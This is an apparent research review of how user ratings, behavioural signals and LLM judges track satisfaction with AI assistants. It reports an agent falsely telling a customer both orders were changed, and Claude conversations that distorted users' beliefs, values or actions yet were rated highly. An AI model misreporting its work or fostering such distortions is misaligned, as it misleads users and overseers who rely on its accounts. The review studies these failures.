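Ratings and results can favor the same design even when they do not match for individual users. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (Bui, Salavath and colleagues, 2026) studied 401 people who wrote about things they were grateful for or wrote a letter of thanks. Half had an AI that suggested words to continue their text (co-writing). The other half had an AI that asked questions, such as how a friendship had influenced a hobby, and left the writing to them. Participants reported their well-being before and after.

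People rated co-writing higher for usability and user experience than a design in which the AI only asked questions. Co-writing also produced larger gains in positive feelings and in the balance of positive over negative feelings, so on these measures the better-rated design had better results. But life satisfaction and gratitude rose by similar amounts with both designs, and people felt more ownership of their text when the AI had only asked questions.

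The agreement between ratings and results is limited evidence, because the same people supplied both within minutes. Someone who felt cheerful after writing may have given the software a better score for that reason. The study also had no group without AI, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the assistant rather than from thinking about a friend for 15 minutes.

Participants in the group with questions could also mark each question as helpful or unhelpful. Bui and colleagues found that people who marked a higher share of their rated questions as helpful gave the system better user-experience scores (correlation 0.33), but did not have significantly larger gains in well-being (correlations from −0.09 to 0.15 across four measures).

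A developer could not use these clicks to work out who had benefited most, but liking the questions may still have been related to benefiting from them. Only 110 people rated any questions, and they liked about 87% of the ones they rated, which leaves little variation to compare. With a sample that small, even the largest of the four correlations could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.3.

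Ratings in the clarifying-questions study also contained some useful information. Participants rated faulty answers 0.35 points less useful than correct ones on a scale from 1 to 7, and both groups accepted correct answers more often. An average across many users might therefore identify the better of two assistants if they differed only in how often they made such mistakes. But 0.35 points is a small drop for an answer that breaks a requirement the user had stated, and a friendlier manner could raise ratings by more than that.

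People can also report some changes in their own behaviour accurately. In the essay experiment, the panel group said they had broken the first task into smaller steps, and their instructions in the second task showed they were still doing so. They did not report setting clearer goals, although their later instructions were clearer. Kewenig and colleagues suggest that a list of steps is easy to notice, whereas a clearer goal may just feel like knowing what you want.

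### When users can see quality as they rate

The experiments differ in how much people could know about the result when they gave their opinion:

| Task | What users could judge at the time | What they could not easily judge |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a business document | The text and the effort it took | How it compared with other people's essays, and what they would remember |
| Programming | The finished code and the time spent on it | How long it would have taken without AI |
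| Advice about a conflict | Whether the advice felt supportive | Its effect on the relationship |
| Everyday decisions | Whether the answer met the listed requirements, if they checked | How the purchase or trip would turn out |
| Checking software against privacy rules | Whether the explanation sounded plausible | Whether a specialist would agree |
| Gratitude writing | Their mood | Whether the benefit would last |

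Ratings are most informative when users can judge the result directly. Users know best whether they feel better, and they can easily see that a hotel is over their budget. But they need a source or an expert to tell whether a confident description of a legal requirement is correct.

Zheng and colleagues compared two kinds of mistake in a pilot study with 21 people. Six noticed that an answer broke a requirement they had in front of them, but only one noticed a factual error, which they could find only by comparing the answer with a source. The sample was tiny, but the difference was large enough that the researchers left factual errors out of the main experiment.

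Even the easier mistakes often went unnoticed, although the requirements stayed on the screen. In the main experiment, people who later said they had noticed a mistake left the faulty paragraph unchanged 24% of the time, compared with 90% for those who said they had only suspected a problem and 92% for those who said they had noticed nothing. A developer who wants ratings to reflect accuracy could therefore ask users to check one specific requirement before they rate the answer. This might make users less satisfied, but their ratings would be better informed.

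Users also need something to compare the result with. The developers in METR's first study knew how long they had worked, but had to guess how long the same task would have taken without AI. Direct comparisons can help when users can see both versions, such as two drafts of an email. They are less useful for a programming task, because a developer will find it easier the second time, whichever tool they used first.

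The wording of the question also affects ratings. People asked "How helpful was the tool?" may weigh the result against the effort, while "Did the answer meet your budget?" is about one result they can check. Ratings from the first question are likely to fall when an assistant makes people work harder, even if they do better. Kewenig and colleagues cite a similar finding from education, where students learned more in active classes but felt they had learned less.

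### What short, paid studies leave out

Most of these experiments lasted less than two hours, so they show first impressions better than settled opinions. Some people who used the planning panels said they needed more time to learn them. A single session can't show whether, with practice, people would finish the panels in two minutes instead of eleven and rate them higher, or get bored and click through without thinking.

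Payment keeps people using a tool they would otherwise abandon. In the gratitude study, participants could not submit their text until 15 minutes had passed. Someone using a similar app at home could close it after two minutes and get none of the later benefits. Kewenig and colleagues make the same point about their panels, which improved essays in the experiment but which people would probably skip if they were optional.

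Paid participants may also care less about the result. Nobody in the clarifying-questions study had to live with the apartment or smart lock they chose. In the essay study, the five best essays on each topic won a bonus of £20 each, but 40% of participants still copied much of the task description into the chatbot during the second task. People writing a proposal for their own boss might plan more carefully and notice more of the assistant's mistakes.

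Some effects take months to appear. Kewenig and colleagues cite large studies in which AI improved students' performance while they had it but led to worse results when they later had to work without it. They also cite a study in which people who practised writing cover letters with AI-written examples put in less effort but later wrote better letters on their own. People in both cases could give high satisfaction ratings during practice, although their skills worsened in the first case and improved in the second.

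A longer experiment could give people an assistant for several weeks, let them turn features off, ask for ratings at the start and end, and then test what they can do without help. METR's experience shows that this may become harder because, as people get used to AI, fewer will agree to work without it, even for pay, and those who refuse may be the ones who benefit most. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, which could keep more of these people in the study but would reveal less about long-term use.

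## Ratings and behaviour in deployed assistants

Researchers can pay participants in experiments to rate an assistant, so almost all of them do. Deployed assistants have far more users, who bring real problems of their own, but most of these users never rate anything. Nonresponse bias occurs when the people who give ratings differ from those who don't. It can be large enough to give the worse of two assistants the higher average rating.

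### How the worse assistant can win

Suppose 10,000 people use an assistant and 80% of them are satisfied. Satisfied users have little reason to rate it, so only 2% do, compared with 8% of dissatisfied users, who are more motivated. The company receives 160 thumbs up and 160 thumbs down, a positivity rate of 50%.

The company then tries a second model with a warmer manner. It satisfies only 70% of users, and 4% of its satisfied users click the thumbs-up. Dissatisfied users vote at the same rate as before.

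| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 8,000 | 7,000 |
| Thumbs up | 160 (2%) | 280 (4%) |
| Dissatisfied users | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Thumbs down | 160 (8%) | 240 (8%) |
| Positivity rate | 50% | 54% |

The second model looks better, although it leaves 1,000 more people dissatisfied. The votes depend on two ratios:

**Thumbs up / thumbs down = (satisfied users / dissatisfied users) × (voting rate of the satisfied / voting rate of the dissatisfied)**

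For the first model, this is 4 × 0.25 = 1, so the votes split evenly. For the second, it is 2.33 × 0.5 = 1.17. Collecting more votes would only make the company more confident in the wrong choice, because neither ratio depends on how many people use the assistant.

The company can also learn very little from the votes about the 9,680 of the first model's 10,000 users who didn't vote. If it knew nothing else about them, the share of all users who were satisfied could be anywhere from 1.6% to 98.4%.

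### How many people vote

Published response rates vary a great deal. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 developers at Google who used Cider Chat, an internal coding assistant, over nine weeks. The developers clicked a thumb on about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%), and about 2% of conversations had at least one vote. OpenHands, a coding agent, asks for a star rating in the chat window each time it finishes a piece of work. About 5% of its sessions got one, according to Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*

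Adobe's early business customers gave ratings more often, on about 24% of their interactions, and 45% of those ratings were positive (Maharaj, Qian and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation and Continual Improvement for an Enterprise AI Assistant*). But two of the ten organisations gave no feedback, and about 30% of all the feedback came from one person. The positivity rate among everyone else could have been anywhere from 21%, if that person gave only positive ratings, to 64%, if they gave only negative ones.

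The type of problem also affects whether people vote. In the design tests described in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, eBay customers readily chose the thumbs when their scenario involved an unhelpful answer. Some people with more serious scenarios, such as a potentially harmful answer, first looked for another way to report it. A company that counts only thumbs may therefore miss some serious failures.

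### What weighting can repair

Companies can correct for some differences by weighting, which means counting some ratings more than others. Suppose half of an assistant's users are on phones and half are on the web, but web users cast 90% of the votes. If 60% of phone users and 90% of web users are satisfied, and satisfied people in each group are as likely to vote as dissatisfied people, the raw positivity rate will be 87%. Giving the two groups equal weight produces the correct figure of 75%.

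Weighting by device works because the company knows which device everyone used. In the example of the two models, voting depended on satisfaction, which the company does not know for users who did not vote. If phone and web users all voted that way, weighting by device would leave the first model's score at 50%.

The company could correct for even this if it knew how often satisfied and dissatisfied users vote. Each thumbs-up for the first model would count as 50 satisfied users, because one in 50 voted, and each thumbs-down would count as 12.5 dissatisfied users. The 160 votes of each kind would then yield the original 8,000 satisfied and 2,000 dissatisfied users. To learn the voting rates, the company would have to survey a random sample of users, including people who never vote, and get most of them to answer.

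Asking people directly can greatly raise the response rate. In a trial described in *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), researchers asked participants for feedback after each completed analysis and received 96 submissions for 111 conversations (86.5%). The true response rate may have been higher because one analysis could take several conversations. But these participants had joined a study, so they may have been more willing to respond than ordinary users. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) also cites earlier work suggesting that frequent requests for feedback can make users less satisfied. A company with many users could avoid this by asking each user only once or twice a year.

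### High ratings for risky conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 563,612 interactions with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, that users had rated with a thumb between October 2024 and November 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic when they wrote the paper. The researchers wanted to know how users rate conversations that could damage their grasp of reality or their ability to act on their own values. A version of Claude read the conversations and graded three risks from none to severe:

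- **Distorted beliefs:** Claude might tell a user that ordinary technical glitches prove that somebody is spying on them.
- **Distorted values:** Claude might declare a partner "toxic", and the user might accept that verdict without considering what they themselves want from a relationship.
- **Distorted actions:** Claude might write every message that the user sends to a romantic interest.

Severe cases are rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, each risk reached the severe level in fewer than one in a thousand.

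Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of the rated interactions, and to a higher share of those with a moderate or severe level of any of the three risks. This held across subject areas. The researchers graded only the potential for harm, so the ratings do not show that users liked being harmed. Some of the partners may really have been abusive, and some of the scripted messages may have been well received. But if users had noticed the risk and disliked it, the ratings should have been lower.

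The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later wrote things like "I should have listened to my own intuition". Positivity was well below the overall rate where users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted judgments that were not their own, but above it where they had adopted false beliefs.

The low ratings partly reflect how the researchers found these cases. They could not observe users' values, so they relied on signs such as regret, and a person expressing regret is unlikely to click the thumbs-up. Someone who sent the message, lost a friend and never mentioned it to Claude would not be included. The result for false beliefs is more informative. The traveller with the Sunday ferry learns the truth when they try to buy a ticket, but someone who comes to believe in a conspiracy may never learn that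 it is false, and so has no reason to give a bad rating.

Sharma and colleagues are careful about what the ratings can support. Users chose whether to vote, and Anthropic's summary of the study says the sample probably overrepresents very good and very bad conversations. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so it can't be traced to a particular reply. The researchers also could not see how the same user would have rated a more cautious reply. The grading is also uncertain. In over 95% of test cases, the model's grade was within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so the two could still have disagreed often.

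The positivity rate rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. Claude may have improved, but the mix of voters may also have changed. Sharma and colleagues point out that as models improve, fewer people may give feedback about basic failures.

### Filling in the missing ratings

Chen and colleagues tried to make up for scarce ratings by predicting the missing ones. They collected over 36,000 sessions in which about 15,000 people used OpenHands for their own programming work. Users rated 1,747 of these sessions, giving an average of 4.07 out of 5 stars.

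The researchers used the rated sessions to train a statistical model that predicts a rating from 15 features. These include the tone and number of the user's messages, the type of task, seven kinds of mistake by the agent, and five actions in Git, a program that developers use to save and share versions of their code. For each version of the agent, they then estimated average satisfaction as follows:

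**Estimated average = R + λ × (U − P)**

R is the average of the real ratings. U is the average predicted rating for unrated sessions, and P is the average predicted rating for rated sessions. The researchers set λ (lambda) from the data so that the predictions count more when they track the real ratings well.

Suppose real ratings average 4.1, and the model predicts an average of 4.0 for rated sessions and 3.8 for unrated ones. With λ at 0.5, the estimate is 4.1 + 0.5 × (3.8 − 4.0) = 4.0. If the model always predicts half a star too many, the estimate doesn't change, because both predicted averages rise equally.

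The method assumes that rated and unrated sessions come from the same distribution, and nonresponse bias violates this assumption. If dissatisfied users are more likely to vote, and the 15 features do not reveal who is dissatisfied, the method's estimate is more precise but still biased.

Chen and colleagues compared the rated and unrated sessions on all 15 features. Rated sessions contained more user messages, with a difference of 0.32 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means no overlap. The other differences were about 0.1 or smaller. The researchers concluded that users who don't rate sessions probably have similar problems to those who do. The comparison is reasonable evidence about the features, but it can't rule out that the two groups felt differently about those problems.

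Adding the model's predictions narrowed the confidence intervals by about 40% on average. On sessions outside the model's training data, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.29 with real ratings, which should narrow the intervals by only about 4% under the standard formula for this kind of estimate. One possible explanation is that the model had trained on ratings from the same sessions that the researchers then used in the comparisons, in which case the intervals would be too narrow.

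### Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and the benchmarks

Chen and colleagues compared versions of the agent by randomly assigning each new conversation to one of them. The table gives the change in satisfaction, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Change to the agent | Real ratings only | With predictions added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.9% (−4.0 to +11.8) | +5.0% (+2.0 to +8.1) |
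| Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 | −7.5% (−13.6 to −1.3) | −6.9% (−11.6 to −2.1) |
| Showing users the agent's plan | +5.3% (−0.3 to +10.9) | +3.1% (+1.4 to +4.9) |
| Changing when the agent condenses its memory | +3.2% (−4.7 to +11.0) | +5.8% (−1.6 to +13.2) |

The paper's main text gives somewhat different figures for the two model comparisons, +5.86% and −7.83%. The drop in satisfaction from Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 is the best supported result because it is clear from the real ratings alone. The gains from the newer Claude model and from showing the plan became statistically significant only when the researchers added the predictions. Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice of model affects satisfaction more than the other changes do, but the memory results are too imprecise to rule out a large effect.

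The researchers matched users' tasks to seven benchmarks, standard sets of problems with automatic scoring. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of the seven kinds of task. The two measures disagreed most on writing programs from scratch, where GPT-5 scored 19 points higher on the benchmark but user satisfaction with it was 17.9% lower. GPT-5 was well ahead on both measures in fixing failures in automated code checks.

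Across the seven kinds of task, the correlation between the differences in benchmark scores and the differences in ratings was −0.18. For the two Claude models, it was 0.66. Neither figure is reliable, because each comes from only seven points, some based on as few as 35 ratings. Benchmarks may still plausibly miss something users care about, because they usually give the agent a complete task and no further input, whereas OpenHands users sent a median of ten messages per session.

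It is unclear from the logs why GPT-5 did worse. The researchers used a language model to identify mistakes from what users wrote. It flagged misunderstandings in 18% of GPT-5's rated sessions, compared with 28% of Claude Sonnet 4's, and unfinished work in 35%, compared with 46%. But GPT-5's users wrote less (13.5 messages on average, against 19.2). They may have had fewer complaints or stopped bothering to make them.

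### Satisfied without seeing the evidence

Customers of Trendyol, Türkiye's largest online marketplace, can ask an assistant about products. It searches for similar questions that sellers have already answered and bases its reply on those answers. In *Whom to Trust?*, Türkmen and Keleş (2026) analysed about 150,000 of these exchanges, along with the customers' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Customers were satisfied in 77.2% of the exchanges.

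A language model also judged whether the earlier answers contained the information the customer needed. Among customers, 79.6% were satisfied when they did and 61.1% when they did not. Customers therefore noticed some of the poorly supported replies, but most were still satisfied with them. Customers never see the retrieved material, and Türkmen and Keleş consider their ratings of such replies unreliable. The analysis did not check the replies against the products, so some may still have been correct.

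The overall satisfaction rate is also a poor way to detect this kind of failure. The three percentages imply that about 13% of exchanges had weak evidence behind them. If that share doubled to 26%, overall satisfaction would fall by only about 2.4 percentage points, and a small change in who votes could easily cause the same drop.

Of the dissatisfied customers who gave a reason, 62.3% called the reply insufficient or incomplete, and only 14.2% called it misleading or incorrect. Customers can spot a gap in a reply more easily than an error. They were satisfied more often with short replies (80.3%) than with long ones (66.6%), though this may be because harder questions needed longer answers.

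All these figures describe customers who chose to vote. Türkmen and Keleş acknowledge that feedback was optional but do not give the response rate, so nobody outside Trendyol can tell whether the 77.2% represents most customers or a small minority.

### One survey, seven assistants

Companies collect ratings of their own assistants in different ways, so outsiders can't use the published ratings to compare them. For *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) asked users of seven assistants the same questions. They received 388 responses, mostly through Reddit forums and professional networks, and based their satisfaction comparisons on the 237 people in the second wave of the survey. People rated each assistant they had used from 1 to 5. The net score is the percentage who were "extremely satisfied" minus the percentage who were dissatisfied.

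| Assistant | Ratings | Average | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 45 | 3.80 | +11.1 |
| ChatGPT | 139 | 3.78 | +8.6 |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 3.78 | +12.5 |
| Gemini | 88 | 3.51 | −4.5 |
| Grok | 26 | 3.50 | 0.0 |
| Mistral | 19 | 3.32 | 0.0 |
| Llama | 21 | 2.95 | −19.0 |

The top three are almost level, but this does not prove that users find them equally good. With 45 ratings, Claude's true average could plausibly be anywhere from 3.5 to 4.1. Awan and colleagues add that a five-point scale can reduce the differences between scores when most people are at least fairly satisfied. The order also depends on how the scores are calculated, since DeepSeek comes first on the net score.

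Average ratings differed much more between groups of ChatGPT users than between the leading assistants. People whose first AI assistant was ChatGPT rated it 4.16 on average, while people who had started with another assistant rated it 2.82. Awan and colleagues suggest that people judge later assistants by the first one they knew. Survivorship may also contribute, because people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it may have stopped using it and so not rated it. Either way, an assistant's average rating depends heavily on what share of its users started with it.

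The survey also shows how missing answers can mislead. According to the paper, 81.4% of people who finished the survey used AI daily, compared with 28.7% of those who stopped partway. But the second figure appears to count everyone who hadn't answered the question as not using AI daily. The paper's other totals imply that 31 of the 42 people who stopped partway but did answer it (74%) were daily users, so most of the gap disappears.

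### What users do after an answer

Behaviour promises a way around all this, because everyone who uses an assistant leaves a record. The difficulty is that each common signal has at least two readings:

| Behaviour | Favourable reading | Unfavourable reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing a request | The answer gave the user a better idea of what to ask | The answer missed the point |
| Copying an answer | The user is about to use it | The user doubts it and wants to check it elsewhere |
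| Leaving without another message | The user got what they needed | The user gave up |
| Coming back | The user values the assistant | The problem is still there, or the user has no real choice |

Maharaj and colleagues treat a misunderstood question as a mild error if the user can rephrase it and get a correct answer, as people do with search engines. They consider answers that look right but are wrong to be the most serious errors, and these give the user no reason to rephrase. An early version of Adobe's assistant had an error rate above 50%, but in surveys and feedback sessions its users did not seem to think it was that high. Counting rephrased requests would also have missed the errors that users did not notice.

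Nam and colleagues checked a related signal, the tone of the developer's next message. A language model classified about 7% of all turns as negative and 1% as positive, together 13 times as many turns as received a thumbs rating. Only 32 turns had both a thumbs rating and a clearly positive or negative follow-up. The two were related (p < 0.01), but this evidence comes entirely from the few developers who vote. A polite rephrasing of the request would count as neutral, however bad the previous answer was. Liu, Zhang and Choi (*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, 2025) studied feedback in follow-up messages from two other collections of conversations and found that it revealed a good deal about users but was a noisy signal for improving a model.

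Some users studied by Sharma and colleagues accepted Claude's drafts with words like "perfect", sent them as written and later regretted it. If copying were taken as a sign of satisfaction, each of those messages would count as a success. The closest check against ratings comes from OpenHands, where pushing code (sending it to a shared project) is a strong sign that someone intends to use it. Sessions with a push got higher ratings, but the correlation was only 0.117, so pushes accounted for little more than 1% of the variation in ratings. A developer may push poor code to save it or to let a colleague fix it.

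Studies differ on what it means when users end a conversation. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages and explains that satisfied users often just end the conversation. GPT-5's users sent fewer messages and gave lower ratings, and Chen and colleagues took this to mean that people had given up early. At Google, however, conversations with a negative tone were longer, lasting about ten turns, compared with six for positive ones and four for neutral ones.

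Data is also missing when users don't reply. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) examined how users responded to nearly 490,000 answers and could include only answers followed by another message. This kind of analysis therefore excludes the last answer in every conversation, which may be the one that solved the problem or drove the user away. In the Google study, a third of conversations had only one message from the developer, so the researchers could not score them.

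Nam and colleagues found that developers with a more positive tone in one four-week period were slightly more likely to use the assistant again in the next four weeks (a correlation of 0.15). Awan and colleagues found that people who used ChatGPT daily rated their satisfaction with it at 3.89, compared with 3.28 for less frequent users. Satisfied people probably use an assistant more, but people can also keep using one out of habit. Sharma and colleagues describe a more worrying group, who would look like the most loyal customers on a chart of daily active users but who returned compulsively, even after saying that they intended to act on their own.

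### Why behaviour is no neutral standard

When ratings and behaviour disagree, behaviour is not necessarily the better guide to what users want, because researchers have to interpret it, and their interpretation can change with the result. Chen and colleagues took low message counts as a sign of disengagement with GPT-5. When they inspected 20 low-rated sessions, they took high message counts as a sign of friction, because users had kept writing to fix repeated failures. Both interpretations may be right, but the researchers already knew the ratings in each case and could not have chosen between the interpretations from a message count alone.

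The product also influences users' behaviour, whether or not they are satisfied. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* found that mouse and eye movements varied widely between users and depended strongly on the length of the response. People have to scroll to read a long answer, so their mouse follows their eyes more closely. An analyst who took this closer match as a sign of interest would partly be measuring response length.

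Choosing which user behaviour to measure also means choosing a goal for the assistant. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) used records of past conversations to steer a chatbot towards responses that showed signs of success, such as getting a reply. Human judges found that several of these signals improved the chatbot's responses overall. But the version that aimed for replies produced the most controversial messages, possibly because people tend to answer when provoked. A version that aimed for joyful and long conversations cut controversial messages from 17% to 8.5%.

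*How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study, found that requests for information or advice scored higher than requests to produce something, both in direct user feedback and in a software classifier's estimates of satisfaction, according to a passage quoted by National Review. The agreement between the two measures makes the finding more credible but doesn't prove it. Thoughtful Technologist's critique of the study, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, notes that people who judged the quality of the same conversations barely agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.13), which makes it hard to check a classifier against human judgments.

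Stated satisfaction is also an imperfect measure. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an automated interviewer that asked people about a chat they had just had. Many gave a perfect 5 when asked for a rating, but the scores that software derived from the same people's interview answers were lower and included quite a few 1s and 2s. The researchers think the interviews are closer to people's true opinions, though the software may also have scored more harshly than the users would have.

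A company could settle some of these questions for its own assistant by picking sessions at random, including ones where the user left without comment, and asking those users a few days later whether they had got what they needed. It would then know how often leaving without comment meant success for different tasks, such as travel planning and programming, which might differ considerably. The company would need to repeat the survey after each major change to the assistant, because a new model can change users' behaviour as well as their satisfaction.

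## Satisfaction scores produced by language models

Surveying a random sample of users takes time, so many developers use an LLM judge instead. Few users rate their conversations, but a company usually has transcripts of all of them, and the judge can score every one. How much a developer can learn about users from these scores depends on what it has checked them against.

### From transcript to score

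The developer starts with a rubric that describes what each score means. The rubric for "user acceptance" in *BoRP* (2026) is based on what the user does after an answer. Strong praise earns a 5, a follow-up question that builds on the answer earns a 4, and a random change of topic earns a 3. Users who point out errors or repeat their question count as less accepting.

A model can also derive the rubric from conversations that people have labelled. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) used one such method, SPUR, then subtracted each conversation's dissatisfaction score from its satisfaction score to get a result between −100 and 100.

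The judge then reads the rubric and a transcript and returns a score, often with a reason. Finally, the developer compares a sample of scores with human labels. In *WildFeedback* (2024), GPT-4 looked for signs of satisfaction such as thanks, praise or a user following the assistant's suggestions. It was right 91.7% of the time, but about 27% of the signs it reported were false alarms, and it missed about 27% of the real ones. These figures imply that about 15% of cases contained such signs, so a judge that never reported any would have been right about 85% of the time.

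These rubrics depend on what users write. The judge would give a high score to the conversation in which the traveller thanked the assistant for a plan with a non-existent ferry, and it would have very little evidence about a user who left without replying.

### Checking scores against the users themselves

The most direct way to check these scores is to compare them with ratings from the people who had the conversations. Wang and colleagues tested several judges against 6,474 ratings that 90 users had given in their planning conversations. Judges given no information about the user did poorly, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.21. A judge that also received a summary of the user's past conversations and ratings reached 0.36.

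Much of that improvement may have come from knowing how generously each user rated. Just reusing a user's rating from a similar earlier situation produced a correlation of 0.33. But the full judge was better at spotting dissatisfied users. Using a stronger model raised the judge's correlation to 0.42 in a test on 20 users. Wang and colleagues recommend the judge only for screening models before a study with real users.

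*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada et al., 2026) tested whether LLM judges could predict users' satisfaction with a tool that writes research reports tailored to the reader. In interviews, 21 computer scientists were satisfied with 73% of what the tool produced. Four LLM judges then predicted which outputs the scientists had liked. For every output that a user disliked, the test included two that the same user liked, so always answering "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time. No judge did significantly better than that, even when given examples and the background material the users had seen.

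Some of the users' reasons were not in the text, such as when they rejected suggestions because they doubted the tool could carry them out. A better prompt or a specially trained judge might improve the results, but Balepur and colleagues found that researchers rarely ask users. Of 31 papers on personalisation at a 2025 conference, 17 used LLM judges and only two included studies with real end users.

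### Inflated and narrow scores

In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions*, Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) used conversations between 25 older adults and a talking robot. The participants had rated their satisfaction, enjoyment and interest, and how strange the conversation felt, on scales from 1 to 5. The researchers gave five language models English translations of the Swedish transcripts and had them answer the same questions from the robot's point of view, rating how the human seemed to feel.

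All five models overestimated the participants' average satisfaction of 3.29, with averages from 3.56 to 4.06. The models' scores also varied less, with a standard deviation of about 0.72, compared with 1.12 for the participants. A company relying on such scores could easily miss its unhappiest users. The correlation between the models' scores and the participants' satisfaction ranged from 0.18 to 0.65. A much simpler program that scores the emotional tone of words reached 0.56.

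The models' ratings were least accurate for strangeness. The stranger participants found the conversation, the more comfortable the models rated them, with correlations from −0.44 to −0.67. Seven participants found the conversation both strange and enjoyable, and the models rated all seven as comfortable. Most of those who found it strange never said so, and the models treated their curiosity about the robot as a positive sign.

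In a small follow-up with four lab members, the model lowered its enjoyment score from 4 to 2 when somebody told the robot "I don't want to talk to you". The evidence from 29 people is limited, but it makes sense that a model can detect feelings people express and miss those they keep to themselves.

The models were also very consistent, with reliability ranging from 0.82 to at least 0.99 when each one scored the same conversations five times. This consistency did not make the scores valid, just as a high Cronbach's alpha would not.

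### Checking scores against outside readers

Most developers find it easier to pay people to read transcripts than to reach the original users. These readers' labels contain some information about users. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), paid online workers were more likely to call a chatbot's message good if the user had given it a thumbs-up. But outside readers can't see everything that shaped a user's opinion, such as the user's expectations. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), expectations still affected ratings after use.

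Outside readers also disagree with each other. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, annotators choosing between systems agreed with each other 47.4% of the time, while two LLM judges agreed with the annotators 59.0% of the time on average. These figures were low partly because annotators often called a tie and the judges rarely did. With ties excluded, the annotators agreed with each other 65.1% of the time and with the judges 76.3% of the time.

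The researchers take this as support for their judges, and it does show that the judges predicted readers' answers well. If two readers each make the more popular choice 80% of the time, independently of each other, they will agree on 68% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A judge that always makes the popular choice will agree with each reader 80% of the time, even if it knows nothing about the user that the readers don't.

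Averaging experts' ratings can also raise an LLM judge's measured agreement with them. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, reports that two experts agreed with each other at 0.40 on one measure, while two LLM judges agreed with the experts' average at 0.63 and 0.65. It warns against concluding that the judges outperformed the experts, because averaging removes some of each expert's individual variation.

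Language models played the users in the persona study, so no real users could resolve the question. The judges ignored task success, as instructed. They preferred a system that adapted to the user's personality to one that did not, by 60% to 35%, although the adaptive system scored slightly lower for truthfulness (4.61 against 4.71 out of 5).

Whether a language model judge agrees with humans can depend on which humans provide the ratings. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from two groups. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with five online workers. Each group's combined ratings were reliable, and the experts predicted the workers' ratings no better than the judge did. A developer's claim that a judge "agrees with humans" is therefore incomplete unless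 it specifies who the raters were.

### GAUGE: satisfied readers and failed tasks

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) examined a common way to choose between customer-service agents. One language model plays the customers, another scores the conversations, and the company releases the agent with the higher score. The Amazon researchers used retail and airline tasks from the benchmark τ²-bench, in which software checks whether the agent achieved the required result, such as changing the right order in a database. Some retail tasks also need a language model's verdict, but that verdict rarely changed the outcome.

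Three annotators rated customer satisfaction from 1 to 7 in 150 transcripts. They saw only what the customer would see, and did not know which agent had written each transcript or whether it had succeeded. Their agreement was 0.79 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ratings by two judge models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, correlated with the annotators' ratings at 0.846 and 0.827, about as closely as the annotators' ratings correlated with each other (0.85).

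The correlation between a model's scores and human scores does not show whether the model gives higher scores than people do. When Claude Opus 4.8 answered as an ordinary shopper, it gave 84 conversations a 5 or more, while the human panel's average was 5 or more for 40.

Of those 40 conversations, 23 had failed (57.5%), nearly the same as the failure rate for all 150 (57.3%). Knowing that the readers were satisfied therefore did not help predict whether the agent had done its job. The correlation between satisfaction and success was −0.147, which could easily be chance. The annotators' ratings of clarity, respect, helpfulness and willingness to return were no more informative.

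In one case, a customer wanted all pending T-shirt orders changed to purple. The agent said it had made both changes, but it had left one order unchanged. The panel gave the conversation 5.5 for satisfaction, and the judge gave it 7.

Bodhwani and colleagues found similar errors in a separate set of maths tutoring conversations. People had rated 31 of these conversations 8 or more out of 10, but 12 of the 31 were incorrect. In one conversation rated 10 out of 10, the tutor worked out that each of 11 players makes 30 passes, then confirmed a total of 165 instead of 330.

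### Making an agent worse on purpose

The researchers then tested whether satisfaction would fall if they impaired an agent. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 12 configurations with the same instructions and tools. Four of these had severe limits, such as a cap on the length of each message or the number of steps. The table compares these four with the three best-equipped configurations, averaging the published results for each group.

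| Measure | Three good configurations | Four degraded configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success (0 to 1) | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Satisfaction, human panel (1 to 7) | 3.85 | 3.35 |
| Satisfaction, model answering as a shopper (1 to 7) | 4.66 | 4.11 |
| Service quality, model checking rules and results (1 to 7) | 4.26 | 2.25 |

The degraded agents' success rate fell almost to zero, while satisfaction fell by about half a point. One agent accounts for much of this difference. It had to stop after six steps and never completed a task, but the panel gave it 4.64, a higher score than any of the three good configurations received. Its messages seemed helpful until the conversation broke off. The other three degraded agents averaged 2.9, so their scores did reflect their problems.

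### What the GAUGE scores measured

The judges accurately reproduced the readers' impression of the service, but that impression was different from task success. Hiring more readers or finding a judge that matched them more closely would therefore not have solved the problem.

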